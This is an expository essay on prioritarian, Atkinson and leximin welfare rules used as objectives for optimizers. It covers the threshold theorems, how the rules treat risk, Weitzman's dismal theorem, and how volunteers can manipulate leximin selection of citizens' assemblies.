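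A prioritarian might respond that small differences stop mattering once both people are very well off. So Nebel and Stefánsson also consider someone who refuses the small trade only at levels up to 100. The table shows what this person must refuse when everyone starts at 75. Each entry is the largest gain to half the population that the theorem shows is too small to justify the loss to the other half.

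| Loss to half the people | Refuses 0.99 against 1 | Refuses 0.95 against 1 | Refuses 0.9 against 1 | Refuses 0.75 against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6,197 |
| 8 | 8 | 13 | 80 | 42,491 |
| 20 | 25 | 101 | 902 | 1.67 million |
| 50 | 80 | 837 | 26,784 | 9.39 billion |

Someone who refuses a loss of 0.75 must prefer an outcome with everyone at 75 to one with half the people at 55 and half at about 1.67 million. This ranking doesn't depend on which outcome came first, so an optimizer with this objective, starting from the unequal outcome, would raise its score by moving everyone to 75, even if the rest of the well-being disappeared.

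The results for a loss of 0.99 look sensible here, but they depend on the cutoff at 100. With a cutoff of 3,000 and everyone at 500, a loss of 100 outweighs a gain of nearly 6 trillion. With no cutoff, a loss of 75 outweighs any gain.

### The threshold for Atkinson functions

The size of a unit of well-being is arbitrary, so it is hard to tell whether 0.9 units is a small amount. Nebel and Stefánsson also proved a version of the theorem that uses percentages. It applies to rules whose rankings stay the same when everyone's level is multiplied by the same positive number, as Atkinson rankings do. If such a rule ranks equality between two people above a 0.5% loss to one and a 1% gain to the other, it must also rank equality above a 2% loss to one and any gain to the other. The rule only has to rank equality above the smaller changes at one starting level, because it must then rank the same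 percentage changes the same way at every level.

For the Atkinson function we can find the exact threshold. Two people are at $w$. One falls to $(1-L)w$ and the other rises to $Gw$. If $\gamma$ is above 1, the trade makes the outcome worse whenever

$$(1-L)^{1-\gamma} + G^{1-\gamma} > 2.$$

As $G$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but stays positive. So if the first term is at least 2, no gain is large enough to justify the loss. This happens when

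$$L \geq 1 - 2^{-1/(\gamma-1)}.$$

| γ | Largest loss accepted for a 1% gain | Loss that outweighs any gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990% | None short of a fall to zero |
| 1.5 | 0.985% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.980% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.971% | 29% |

At $\gamma = 1$, doubling one person's level makes up for halving the other's. When $\gamma$ is below 1, a large enough gain for one person can make up even for the other's fall to zero.

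The 0.5% example is less damaging to prioritarians than it looks, because an Atkinson function needs a $\gamma$ of about 96 to produce that refusal, which is not mild priority. A more practical worry is that intuitions about small trades are too imprecise to choose between $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$. In the table, the largest acceptable loss for a 1% gain differs by only about a hundredth of a percentage point between them, yet losing half outweighs any gain only at $\gamma = 2$.

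### How prioritarians can reply

Some prioritarians may accept the large-stakes results. Atkinson functions with $\gamma$ above 1 cap how much one person's well-being can contribute, so further gains eventually hardly matter. Nebel and Stefánsson reply that a cap does not explain why such a small loss should outweigh everything below it. They also ask why someone who accepts these results would not adopt leximin.

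That last argument seems hasty. At $\gamma = 2$, a 12.5% gain to one person makes up for a 10% loss to an equally placed other, whereas leximin would reject this trade however large the gain. But the large-stakes results are still hard to accept. Stefánsson (2021), in *Should welfare equality be a global priority?*, imagines a generation that could give up less than 10% of its well-being to make an investment with enormous benefits for an equally large generation a century later. Most people would probably call this an improvement if the earlier generation is well off.

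A prioritarian who approves of the investment at a cost of 8% has to give less priority to the worse off when the stakes are small. Suppose Ann and Bob could each earn £20,000 a year, or Ann could earn £20,200 and Bob £19,820, and their well-being is proportional to their income. An Atkinson prioritarian who approves of the investment cannot prefer the equal incomes, even though they total only £20 less.

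This may be the best reply, and it gives up less of prioritarianism than Nebel and Stefánsson suggest. It brings prioritarianism close to utilitarianism, as they think, but only for people who are nearly equal. At $\gamma = 1$, a person at a tenth of another's level still gets ten times the weight, and most of the appeal of prioritarianism lies in cases like that, where one person is much worse off.

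One could also distrust the intuitions. People may not really grasp what a life at level 1.67 million is like, and their dislike of tiny inequalities may be left over from experience with large ones. Nebel and Stefánsson grant that both explanations may have some merit. However, a prioritarian who distrusts all such judgments has no basis left for choosing a weight. A prioritarian also can't adjust the well-being numbers until the results look right, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a measure of well-being has to be plausible independently of the moral ranking. Otherwise anyone could relabel $g(w)$ as well-being and call the prioritarian sum utilitarian.

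Nebel and Stefánsson themselves would rather keep both sets of intuitions and look for a different theory, though they are pessimistic about finding one.

### Weights that depend on rank

One candidate is the family of generalized Gini rules, which weight people by rank, like the rule with weights of three, two and one in the example of Able, Baker and Rick. With two people, if such a rule rejects a loss of 0.5 to the worse-off person for a gain of 1 to the other, this implies only that the worse-off person's weight is more than twice the other's. The rule must then also reject a loss of 8 for a gain of 16, but it may allow that loss for a somewhat larger gain.

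The problem comes back in larger populations. Nebel and Stefánsson consider 10,000 people ranked from worst off to best off, and a rule that rejects any trade in which one person loses 0.9 so that the person just above gains 1. Each person's weight must then be more than 10/9 times the weight of the person just above. Over 5,000 ranks, this multiplies to a factor of about $6 \times 10^{228}$. Starting from equality, the rule must therefore reject a loss of 2 to each person in one half of the population even if everyone in the other half would gain $10^{229}$. If the rule rejects the small trade only within the poorest tenth, a loss of 2 to each person in that tenth still outweighs a gain of $10^{43}$ to each of the others.

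The standard Gini rule avoids these results. It gives the best-off person a weight of 1, the next person 3, then 5, 7 and so on, so further down the ranking, adjacent people have nearly equal weights. But for the same reason, it accepts a loss of 0.9 to the 11th best-off person for a gain of 1 to the 10th, and likewise for every adjacent pair below them. It refuses such trades only among the ten best-off people, where priority seems to matter least.

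Under rank-weighted rules, an optimizer can reach extreme results just by affecting more people, even if it offers no one a larger gain than before.

Nebel and Stefánsson also test a rule that takes average well-being and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. Ann and Bob are at $w$, and Cat and Dan are at $w + 100$. Raising Ann by 1 and lowering Bob by 0.99 hardly changes the standard deviation, so the rule rejects this trade only if the multiple is enormous. With a multiple that large, if all four people started at the same level, the rule would also reject a change that lowered two of them by 1 and raised the other two by a million.

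### Limits on adding up small losses

Prioritarian sums can also seem to give the worst-off too little. A trivial gain to each of enough very rich people outweighs rescuing one person from extreme poverty. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne looked for a rule that prevents this without giving the worst-off absolute priority.

They want the rule to meet two conditions. First, for any gain to a very poor person, there should be some loss small enough to be worth imposing on every very rich person to secure that gain, however many rich people there are. Second, in a large enough population, a small enough loss to one person should be worth imposing if everyone else gains enough. Prioritarian sums violate the first condition, and leximin violates the second.

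Fleurbaey and colleagues proved that no rule meets both conditions if it also avoids cycles and gives the same ranking when we copy everyone in both outcomes the same number of times. In their example, 100 people are at 0 and 400 are at 200. Suppose raising one poor person from 0 to 3 is worth a loss of 1 to every rich person. After a hundred such improvements, the poor are all at 3 and the rich are all at 100. But suppose we also think, for a group of five, that (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) is better than (3, 100, 100, 100, 100). Copying each person a hundred times gives the first and last outcomes of the sequence, so the first is better than the last, which completes a cycle.

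If designers give both judgments to an optimizer that approves one policy at a time, it can approve a hundred improvements and end up with an outcome that its own objective ranks below the one it started from.

Fleurbaey and colleagues describe several ways to avoid this problem, each with a serious drawback. One is to give absolute priority to people below a poverty line. A tiny gain to someone just under the line could then justify bringing everyone above it down to the line. Another is to double the weight at each step down the ranking, so that the worst-off person's weight exceeds everyone else's combined. This rule ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), but (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10).

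A different approach defines each person's complaint as the gap between how they fare and the best they could have had, and minimizes the largest complaint. Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate it by measuring complaints as differences in the square root of well-being. In a smaller version of their example, three poor people and one rich person can have well-being levels of (1, 1, 1, 15) or (1, 1, 0, 16). The third poor person's complaint in the second outcome is 1, while the rich person's complaint in the first is 0.13, so the rule selects the first outcome.

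Now suppose the optimizer discovers that (0, 0, 0, 25) is also possible. The rich person could have had 25, so their complaint in the first outcome rises to 1.13. The largest complaint in each of the other two outcomes is 1, and fewer people have it in (1, 1, 0, 16), so the rule switches to that outcome. A poor person loses their only unit because the optimizer found an option it did not choose. Leximin and prioritarian sums do not have this problem, since their ranking of two outcomes never depends on a third. Fleurbaey and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether such dependence is acceptable.

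### Setting the weight from everyday choices

Researchers already use this family of functions as objectives for automated decisions. They often write it as a power mean, which raises each person's utility to a power $p$, averages the results, and takes the $p$-th root. For a fixed population, this gives the same ranking as an Atkinson function with $\gamma = 1 - p$. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) considers an AI agent that governs by maximizing a power mean of citizens' utilities, and *Optimal Voting* (2026) optimizes voting rules for a chosen $p$.

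Somebody still has to choose the parameter $\gamma$. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) shows how to learn it from a policy maker's past decisions, even when the data are noisy. Health economists instead ask the public. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) told people that the poorest fifth of the population could expect 62 years in full health and the richest fifth 74, then asked them to choose between two programs. One would add 7 years for the rich and 3 for the poor. The other would add 3 years for the rich and between 2 and 8 for the poor, depending on the question. The median of 244 usable answers implied $\gamma = 10.95$.

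Robson and colleagues offer this figure for use in health policy and apply it to reminders for bowel cancer screening. A universal reminder would produce 4,000 years of healthy life per 100,000 people, and a reminder targeted at poorer areas would produce 3,850. With $\gamma = 10.95$, the targeted reminder ranks higher. This is a reasonable use of the survey, since the two reminders differ by an average of less than a day of healthy life per person.

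The same weight gives extreme results for large changes. By the Atkinson formula, a 6.7% loss to one person outweighs any gain to someone equally well off. If two people can each expect 70 healthy years, a treatment that takes 5 years from one of them would be unacceptable even if it gave the other a thousand more. The threshold rises slowly with the number of beneficiaries $m$, as $1 - (m+1)^{-1/(\gamma-1)}$. At $\gamma = 10.95$, one person's loss of just over half outweighs any gain to a thousand others, and a loss of just over three quarters outweighs any gain to a million.

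The surveys don't measure the weight precisely either. Robson and colleagues cite an earlier English study that got 28.9, which would lower the threshold for one beneficiary from 6.7% to 2.5%. They suggest that finer answer steps, face-to-face interviews or the lack of an explanatory video may explain the difference.

*Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) found a median $\gamma$ of 9.1, which gives a threshold of about 8%. Its answer scale was coarse near this value. If a respondent's answers implied that 4 years for the poor were just enough, $\gamma$ was 6.19. At 3.5 years it was 9.13, and at 3 years it was infinite. Only 35 of the 440 respondents in the analysis gave the median pattern of answers, while 154 were at the most egalitarian extreme and 132 at the extreme most favorable to the rich.

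The problem also arises when we use income as a proxy for well-being. Nebel and Stefánsson show that someone who refuses, at every level of wealth up to $100,000, to impose a $500 loss on one person to give another $1,000 must also refuse, at $75,000, to impose an $8,000 loss on one person to give another $17 trillion.

Part of the problem comes from extending a formula far beyond the choices used to fit it. The English survey asked about lives of at most 81 healthy years. Suppose a designer keeps $\gamma = 10.95$ up to 81 and continues $g$ as a straight line from there. The formula still implies the same survey choices, but a gain of about 22 years is now enough to outweigh the 5-year loss from 70. However, people above 81 get no priority over one another. The fix also works only if the range with strong priority is narrow, because Nebel and Stefánsson's results for levels up to 100 hold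 even if $g$ is a straight line above 100.

A weak optimizer would rarely run into these cases, because it could not produce such large gains. A more capable one could, but it might also find a way to compensate the losers with a tiny share of the gain, as with leximin's extreme trades. Compensation is much harder in Stefánsson's example, because people living a century from now cannot send part of their gain back. An optimizer using the English weight would turn down an investment that lowers the present generation's well-being by 7%, however much it would benefit an equally large later generation that would otherwise be just as well off.

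## Risky treatments and policies: how the rules judge chances of harm

Most treatments and policies change people's chances of good and bad outcomes, so a rule for ranking outcomes has to be extended to rank chances. A prioritarian has to decide whether to favor people with poor prospects or people who end up badly off, and these two priorities can conflict even when a choice affects only one person.

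### A patient with two possible futures

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, imagined a patient who will develop either a very severe impairment or a slight one, with equal probability. Each impairment has its own treatment, but the patient can have only one treatment and must take it before anyone knows which impairment will develop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a version of the case with numbers, in which the patient is called Anandi.

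| Treatment for | Level if severe | Level if slight | Expected level | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.323 |
| Slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.288 |

The treatment for the slight impairment gives Anandi the higher expected level, which is the average of the possible levels weighted by their probabilities. But suppose a prioritarian takes the square root of each possible level before averaging, which amounts to using an Atkinson function with $\gamma = 0.5$. The treatment for the severe impairment then ranks higher. Even this mild priority leads the prioritarian to choose a lower expected level for Anandi, with no gain to anyone else.

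Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue in *Equality versus Priority* (2018) that this ignores a good justification for treating the slight impairment. Whoever provides that treatment can tell Anandi, however things turn out, that it was the best choice for her given what was known.

They also object that the prioritarian handles one person's two possible futures as if they were two people's lives. Suppose Bernard will certainly develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one. We can raise Bernard from 2 to 4 or Chimwala from 7 to 10. The sum of square roots is higher if we treat Bernard, by the same arithmetic as before. But if we treat Chimwala, Bernard has a complaint that Anandi would not have, because he never had any chance of gaining.

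### What prioritarians say in reply

Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, denies that the prioritarian answer is counterintuitive. The very severe impairment in the original case leaves the patient unable even to sit up for much of the day, and it seems natural to think that helping with that matters more. A weakness of this reply is that Otsuka and Voorhoeve define well-being by what a calm, fully informed person would choose for their own sake under risk, so the numbers already reflect how bad the severe impairment is.

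Another reply that depends on the definition is that a chance of losing a unit may be worse for a person than an equal chance of gaining one is good. If the function that describes this caution is the same as the prioritarian's $g$, treating the severe impairment is in Anandi's own interest and the conflict disappears. That is possible only if the well-being numbers don't come from choices between gambles. Numbers that come from such choices already include people's caution, and applying $g$ adds priority on top of it.

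Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, starts from a case where most people would agree with prioritarians. Tom is at level 10 and Ted at 80, or the reverse, with equal probability. We can raise whoever is at 10 to 20, or whoever is at 80 to 91. Helping the better-off person gives both men a higher expected level, 50.5 instead of 50. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that in cases like this we should still help the worse-off person. If Ted is removed from the case, Tom's possible levels and their probabilities stay the same, so Parfit asks why Tom's complaint about being left at 10 should be any weaker.

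The obvious difference is that when Ted is involved, someone else got the benefit. The dispute is mainly about whether that is enough to change the decision, and it is hard to see what further argument would settle it. Parfit also proposed a hybrid view, in which a benefit counts for more if the recipient's expected level of well-being is low, and also if their final level is low. Otsuka and Voorhoeve find this the most plausible form of prioritarianism, but it can still lead to a choice against Anandi's interests.

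Other prioritarians limit the view to conflicts between people, so that it does not apply to Anandi at all. But a health service rarely treats one patient in isolation. Suppose a million patients each face Anandi's odds independently. About half of them will turn out to have the severe impairment, so many patients' interests will conflict once the outcomes are known. Treating everyone for the severe impairment gives each patient half a unit less expected well-being than treating everyone for the slight one. A doctor who considers each patient alone would treat the slight impairment, while a ministry that sets one policy for all the same patients might well treat the severe one.

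### Ex ante, ex post and equally distributed equivalents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways to extend a prioritarian ranking to risky choices:

- Ex post: add up $g(w)$ across people in each possible outcome, then average these sums by probability.
- Ex ante: work out each person's expected level first, then apply $g$ to it and add up.
- Equally distributed equivalent: for each possible outcome, find the single level that would be exactly as good if everyone had it, then average those levels by probability.

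The rules can disagree about a gamble involving two people, Carlie and Dave. A fair coin decides which of them ends up at 80 and which at 20. We compare this gamble with giving both 50 for certain, or both 46, using square roots throughout.

| Rule | Gamble on 80 and 20 | Both at 50 | Both at 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | 13.42 | 14.14 | 13.56 |
| Ex ante | 14.14 | 14.14 | 13.56 |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 45 | 50 | 46 |

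The ex post and equally-distributed-equivalent rules rank a guaranteed 46 each for Carlie and Dave above the gamble, although each of them expects 50 from the gamble. So these rules violate ex ante Pareto, the axiom that an option is better if it gives some people better prospects and nobody worse ones. The ex ante rule ranks the gamble higher. But however the coin lands, one person ends up at 80 and the other at 20, which the prioritarian ranking counts as worse than both at 46. The ex ante rule therefore violates state dominance, the axiom that an option is better if its outcome is better whatever happens.

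No choice of $g$ avoids this. Every prioritarian ranking satisfies Pigou-Dalton, so it puts (50, 50) above (80, 20). By continuity, it also puts $(50 - \varepsilon, 50 - \varepsilon)$ above (80, 20) for some small $\varepsilon > 0$. State dominance then requires choosing a guaranteed $50 - \varepsilon$ for both people over the gamble, while ex ante Pareto requires choosing the gamble.

Leximin has the same problem on a larger scale, because it ranks (20.1, 20.1) above (80, 20). If it satisfies state dominance, each person loses nearly 30 units of expected well-being. The utilitarian sum satisfies both axioms, but only by ranking (80, 20) and (50, 50) equally.

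The ex ante rule never acts against everyone's prospects, which seems a reason for a designer to choose it, but it can approve a gamble that leaves almost everyone worse off. Suppose a hundred people are at 50, and an optimizer can move one of them, chosen at random, to 5,001 and the other 99 to 0. Everyone's expected level rises to 50.01, so the ex ante rule approves, however strong its priority for the worse off, and so does leximin applied to expected levels. An optimizer that can assign outcomes to people by lottery can give everyone the same prospects, and an ex ante rule then just maximizes the total.

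The ex ante rule's recommendation also changes as information arrives. Otsuka and Voorhoeve imagine a parent who knows that one of two children, Frank or Gwyneth, will become disabled, but not which. In the suburb the healthy child will be at 70 and the disabled one at 30, and in the city they will be at 60 and 39. Before the diagnosis, each child expects 50 in the suburb and 49.5 in the city, so the rule favors the suburb. After the diagnosis, the rule with square-root weights favors the city. A parent who follows the rule and can wait for the diagnosis will therefore choose the city whichever child is diagnosed, which lowers both children's expected levels from 50 to 49.5. Better forecasting has the same effect as waiting, so the more capable an optimizer using the ex ante rule becomes, the more it will behave like one using the ex post rule.

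If Anandi is the only person, the equally-distributed-equivalent rule maximizes her expected well-being, because the equivalent level is her own level. But the rule violates separability, so adding people whom the treatment does not affect can change its choice. With eight such people at level 1, it switches to treating the severe impairment. A single unaffected person at level 53 is also enough. In a population of any realistic size, it therefore makes the same choice for Anandi as the ex post rule.

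### The expected minimum in a large population

No utility function can represent leximin, so it has no score to average across possible outcomes. An engineer who wants something similar under risk might maximize the expected minimum, which is the average of the worst-off person's level in each possible outcome, weighted by probability. This is much less cautious than the maximin decision rule that Harsanyi rejected, which judges an option only by its worst possible result. However, maximizing the expected minimum becomes more cautious as the number of people grows.

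Suppose everyone is at 50. A policy would raise each person to 51, except that each person independently has a one-in-a-million chance of dropping to 0. With $n$ people, the lowest level is 51 if nobody is unlucky and 0 otherwise. The rule accepts the policy if

$$51 \times (1 - 10^{-6})^n > 50.$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$n < \frac{\ln(51/50)}{-\ln(1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 19{,}802.6.$$

So the rule accepts the policy for a town of 19,802 people and refuses it for a town of 19,803, although each person's expected level under the policy is 50.99995 in both. Two towns of 15,000 would each adopt the policy, but if they merged, their joint council would have to repeal it. A large population lowers the minimum by chance alone, much as it does when the readings contain errors.

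The results are much worse at the scale of a country. Suppose ten million people are at 50 and each already faces an independent one-in-a-million risk of dropping to 0. Someone will almost certainly drop to 0, so the expected minimum is only about 0.0023. An optimizer could score higher by guaranteeing everyone a level of 0.003, which would take away almost everything anyone has.

The rule also favors linking people's risks together. If a million people at 51 each face an independent one-in-a-million risk of dropping to 0, the expected minimum is about 18.8. If they instead face a 1% chance of all dropping to 0 together, it is 50.5. The rule ranks the second case higher, even though its expected number of victims is 10,000 rather than one. A capable optimizer could link risks in this way, whereas a weak one mostly has to accept them as they are.

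An ex post prioritarian sum, by contrast, adds up the same calculation for each person, so it gives the same answer for any $n$. That answer depends on the shape of $g$ near zero. If $g$ is the square root, the policy is an improvement. If $\gamma$ is 1 or more, $g$ falls to minus infinity at 0, so no gain can justify even a tiny chance of reaching 0.

The answer can reverse if the unlucky people fall to some low level above 0. At $\gamma = 2$, the policy gives the higher sum as long as they stay above about 0.0026. At the English survey's $\gamma = 10.95$, they must stay above about 14.8. A designer who has never thought carefully about lives at such levels may decide the question unknowingly by choosing $\gamma$.

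### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Climate economists have argued about a similar problem for years. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that very unlikely disasters can make the expected value of protecting the future infinite, a result economists call the dismal theorem.

Weitzman's model has one representative person and two periods, the present and a time roughly two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and $c$ in the future, after subtracting climate damage. The value of consuming $c$ is $c^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, which is the Atkinson formula, but here $\gamma$ measures aversion to risk. Weitzman asks how much consumption people should give up today to have one more certain unit in the future. The answer is the average of $c^{-\gamma}$ over the possible levels of $c$, multiplied by a constant for discounting. Here $c^{-\gamma}$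 is the value of an extra unit when future consumption is $c$.

1. Write $y = \ln c$, so that $c^{-\gamma} = e^{-\gamma y}$. This grows exponentially as $y$ falls.
2. If $y$ has a normal distribution with a known spread, the probability of very low values shrinks even faster than $e^{-\gamma y}$ grows. The average is finite.
3. In reality nobody knows the spread, and people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the spreads that remain possible turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of $y$.
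4. Exponential growth eventually outruns any power, so the average is infinite.

Taken literally, the result implies that society should give up almost everything today for one extra guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. Discounting does not change this, because infinity multiplied by a positive constant is still infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them makes the average finite, so an optimizer cannot escape the result by learning faster.

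The theorem requires that the value of an extra unit of consumption rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that the possible spread, and so the possible damage, have no upper limit. To illustrate this for the climate, Weitzman assumed a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures extremely crude.

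In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the economist William Nordhaus (2010) attacks both assumptions. He imagines a killer asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, we should pay even if the probability of impact is $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. But real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when avoiding them would be ruinously expensive. Nordhaus also argues from ice-core records that doubling carbon dioxide can warm the planet by at most about 12°C, and the theorem does not apply if warming has a firm limit. Weitzman had anticipated this point, writing that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much damage such temperatures would do.

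Nordhaus then looked at how often economies have collapsed. Suppose the probability that consumption falls below $c$ is proportional to $c^a$ when $c$ is small. The average of $c^{-\gamma}$ is then finite only if $\gamma$ is below $a$. Using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he estimated $a$ at about 4.2 for large declines in output generally, and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. Taking $a$ to be about 3, he concluded that the theorem applies only if $\gamma$ is at least 4, which is more risk aversion than people normally show. The threshold seems to be 3 instead, because his estimates describe the cumulative probability while his formula uses the density. This correction weakens his conclusion but doesn't overturn it.

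The problem is worse for a prioritarian objective, because the health surveys in England and the US implied a $\gamma$ of 9 to 11, and the expected score itself is finite only if $\gamma - 1$ is below $a$. If a designer applied the English weight to risks with Nordhaus's tail, the expected score would be minus infinity. This extrapolates beyond both sources, since the survey covered years of healthy life and no country's output has ever fallen to zero. But an optimizer that plans for remote possibilities has to extrapolate in this way.

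One remedy is to set a floor on the levels used in the objective. Weitzman does something similar with a parameter for how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilization's extinction, and acknowledges that the results depend heavily on its value. With $\gamma = 10.95$ and $a = 4.2$, making a very low floor ten times lower multiplies the expected loss by more than 500,000, so the designer's guess about the floor largely determines the policy.

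Nordhaus also points out that the theorem contains no policies. If no available policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes give no reason to prefer one policy to another. An optimizer that only compares expected scores would miss this. When every option leaves some chance of reaching zero and $\gamma$ is 1 or more, every expected score is minus infinity, so the objective ranks a good climate policy no higher than a bad one. Comparing two policies outcome by outcome could still work, because outcomes that are the same under both would cancel.

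People often avoid the problem by ignoring remote risks. Nordhaus gives the example of a building code based on the worst earthquake expected in a century, which might keep buildings 100 meters from a fault. As planners consider rarer earthquakes, the safe distance usually levels off. Under the conditions of the dismal theorem, it keeps growing, perhaps to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000. A planner who stops at the hundred-year earthquake gets a usable answer from a faulty objective, but an optimizer that can model the million-year earthquake keeps increasing the distance.

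## Selecting citizens' assemblies by leximin: a deployed rule and its manipulation

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen residents who study a policy question, hear from experts and make recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters repealed it in a 2018 referendum (Flanigan and Volić 2026, *The New Mathematics of Democracy*). Many organizers now choose the members by applying leximin to each volunteer's chance of getting a seat rather than to well-being. The software sets these chances itself, so it doesn't have to estimate them, but it does have to rely on what volunteers report about themselves.

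### Choosing a panel from volunteers

Organizers first write to thousands of randomly chosen households. The people who respond form the pool, and some groups respond much more often than others. A simple draw would usually produce a panel with too many graduates, for example, so organizers set quotas. Climate Assembly UK had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats. According to Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*, 88 seats went to urban residents and 22 to rural residents, because about 80% of the UK's population is urban. The organizers calculated quotas for their other criteria in the same way.

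A panel is valid if it has the right number of members, $k$, and meets every quota. A selection algorithm runs a lottery over valid panels, and volunteer $i$'s chance of a seat is

$$\pi_i = \text{the total probability of the panels that include } i.$$

With $n$ volunteers, equal treatment would give everyone a chance of $k/n$, but the quotas usually rule this out. The chances add up to $k$ in every lottery, so a utilitarian sum ranks all lotteries equally, and the choice between them depends only on how they distribute the chances.

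Older algorithms added people to the panel one at a time and tried only to meet the quotas. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, compute the whole lottery first and then draw from it. Their Leximin algorithm makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. There are far too many valid panels to list, so the algorithm builds up a short list:

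1. It starts with a few valid panels and finds the best lottery over them.
2. It searches for the valid panel that would improve the lottery most.
3. It adds that panel and finds the best lottery again.
4. It stops when no other panel would help. The lottery is then provably the best over all valid panels, including those the algorithm never listed.

A short list is enough because the objective depends only on individual chances, and many different lotteries produce the same chances.

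Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues compared Leximin with Legacy, the algorithm previously used by the Sortition Foundation, a British organization that recruits panels. They had data from ten real assemblies, and the table shows five of them.

| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, Legacy | Lowest chance, Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 161 | 44 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% |
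| 312 | 35 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |

In nine of the ten assemblies, Legacy gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. Under Leximin, the lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of the average. In the median assembly, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under Legacy than anyone had under Leximin.

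By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used leximin for more than 40 panels. Panelot, a free website that hosts leximin and related algorithms, drew 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025, according to Flanigan and Volić. The Sortition Foundation's *Sortition Algorithms Documentation* now lists maximin as the default and leximin as an option. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) also uses leximin, to draw representative panels of the people whose ratings train a language model.

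### Why lying pays

Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, give an example with proportions based on a real assembly. A climate policy panel has 10 seats, 8 for people who are more concerned about climate change and 2 for people who are less concerned. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and 4 are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who answers honestly has an 8/96 chance of being selected, or about 8%. One who claims to be less concerned competes with 4 others for 2 seats and has a 40% chance. If that volunteer is selected, the more concerned group has 9 seats instead of 8.

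Leximin isn't responsible for this incentive. Any algorithm that meets the quotas and treats people with the same answers alike will create it.

When there are quotas on at least two features, a volunteer can sometimes go from no chance of a seat under leximin to a certain one by lying, however large the pool. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues proved this for a relaxed version of the problem in which quotas have to hold only on average, but it can also happen with exact quotas.

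Suppose a panel of 10 must have 5 graduates and 5 non-graduates, and 5 people who are more concerned and 5 who are less concerned. The 200 volunteers are 160 concerned graduates, 20 less concerned graduates and 20 concerned non-graduates. To meet both quotas, a panel must have equal numbers of concerned graduates and less concerned non-graduates. Nobody in the second group volunteered, so none of the 160 concerned graduates can be selected.

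Now one of the concerned graduates claims to be a less concerned non-graduate. Let $q$ be the probability that the liar gets a seat. Whenever the liar gets one, so does one of the other 159 concerned graduates, so each of them has a chance of $q/159$. This is the lowest chance in the pool, and Leximin raises it as far as possible by setting $q = 1$, which guarantees the liar a seat and gives each of the 159 honest graduates a chance of 0.63%.

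A prioritarian objective does no better in this pool. Every Atkinson rule also sets $q = 1$, however small $\gamma$ is, because the 159 others have no chance of selection unless the liar is seated. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues proved their general result for both leximin and the sum of logarithms.

### Penalizing high chances

Both objectives raise low chances without regard to how high the highest one gets. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues therefore propose minimizing

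$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\pi_i - \frac{k}{n}\right|^p, \qquad p > 1,$$

which penalizes large deviations from the average in either direction. As $p$ grows, the largest deviation dominates, and in the limit the rule in effect minimizes the highest chance. This limiting rule is called Minimax.

They proved that the most a liar can gain then falls as $O(1/n^{1-1/p})$ in the number of volunteers $n$. At $p = 2$, quadrupling the number of volunteers halves the bound. As $p$ grows, the rate approaches $1/n$, and in some pools no objective can achieve a faster rate than that.

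The proof assumes that a few common types of volunteer could fill a valid panel by themselves, and that each of these types makes up a substantial share of the pool. Such panels remain available after someone lies, and because each type has many members, a lottery over these panels can keep everyone's chance of selection within a fixed multiple of $k/n$. The lottery that minimizes the sum above may give someone a higher chance, but only by a factor of about $n^{1/p}$.

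Tests on eight real datasets support the theory. The researchers duplicated each pool until it had at least 100 volunteers per seat. Under Leximin, a volunteer could still gain a great deal by lying about a single feature, while under $p = 2$ and Minimax the possible gain fell quickly as the pools grew. One effective lie against Leximin was to claim, for every feature, the value most underrepresented among volunteers. A volunteer needs no access to the algorithm to do this, only a good guess about who tends not to volunteer. Nobody in the eight original pools had that combination of features.

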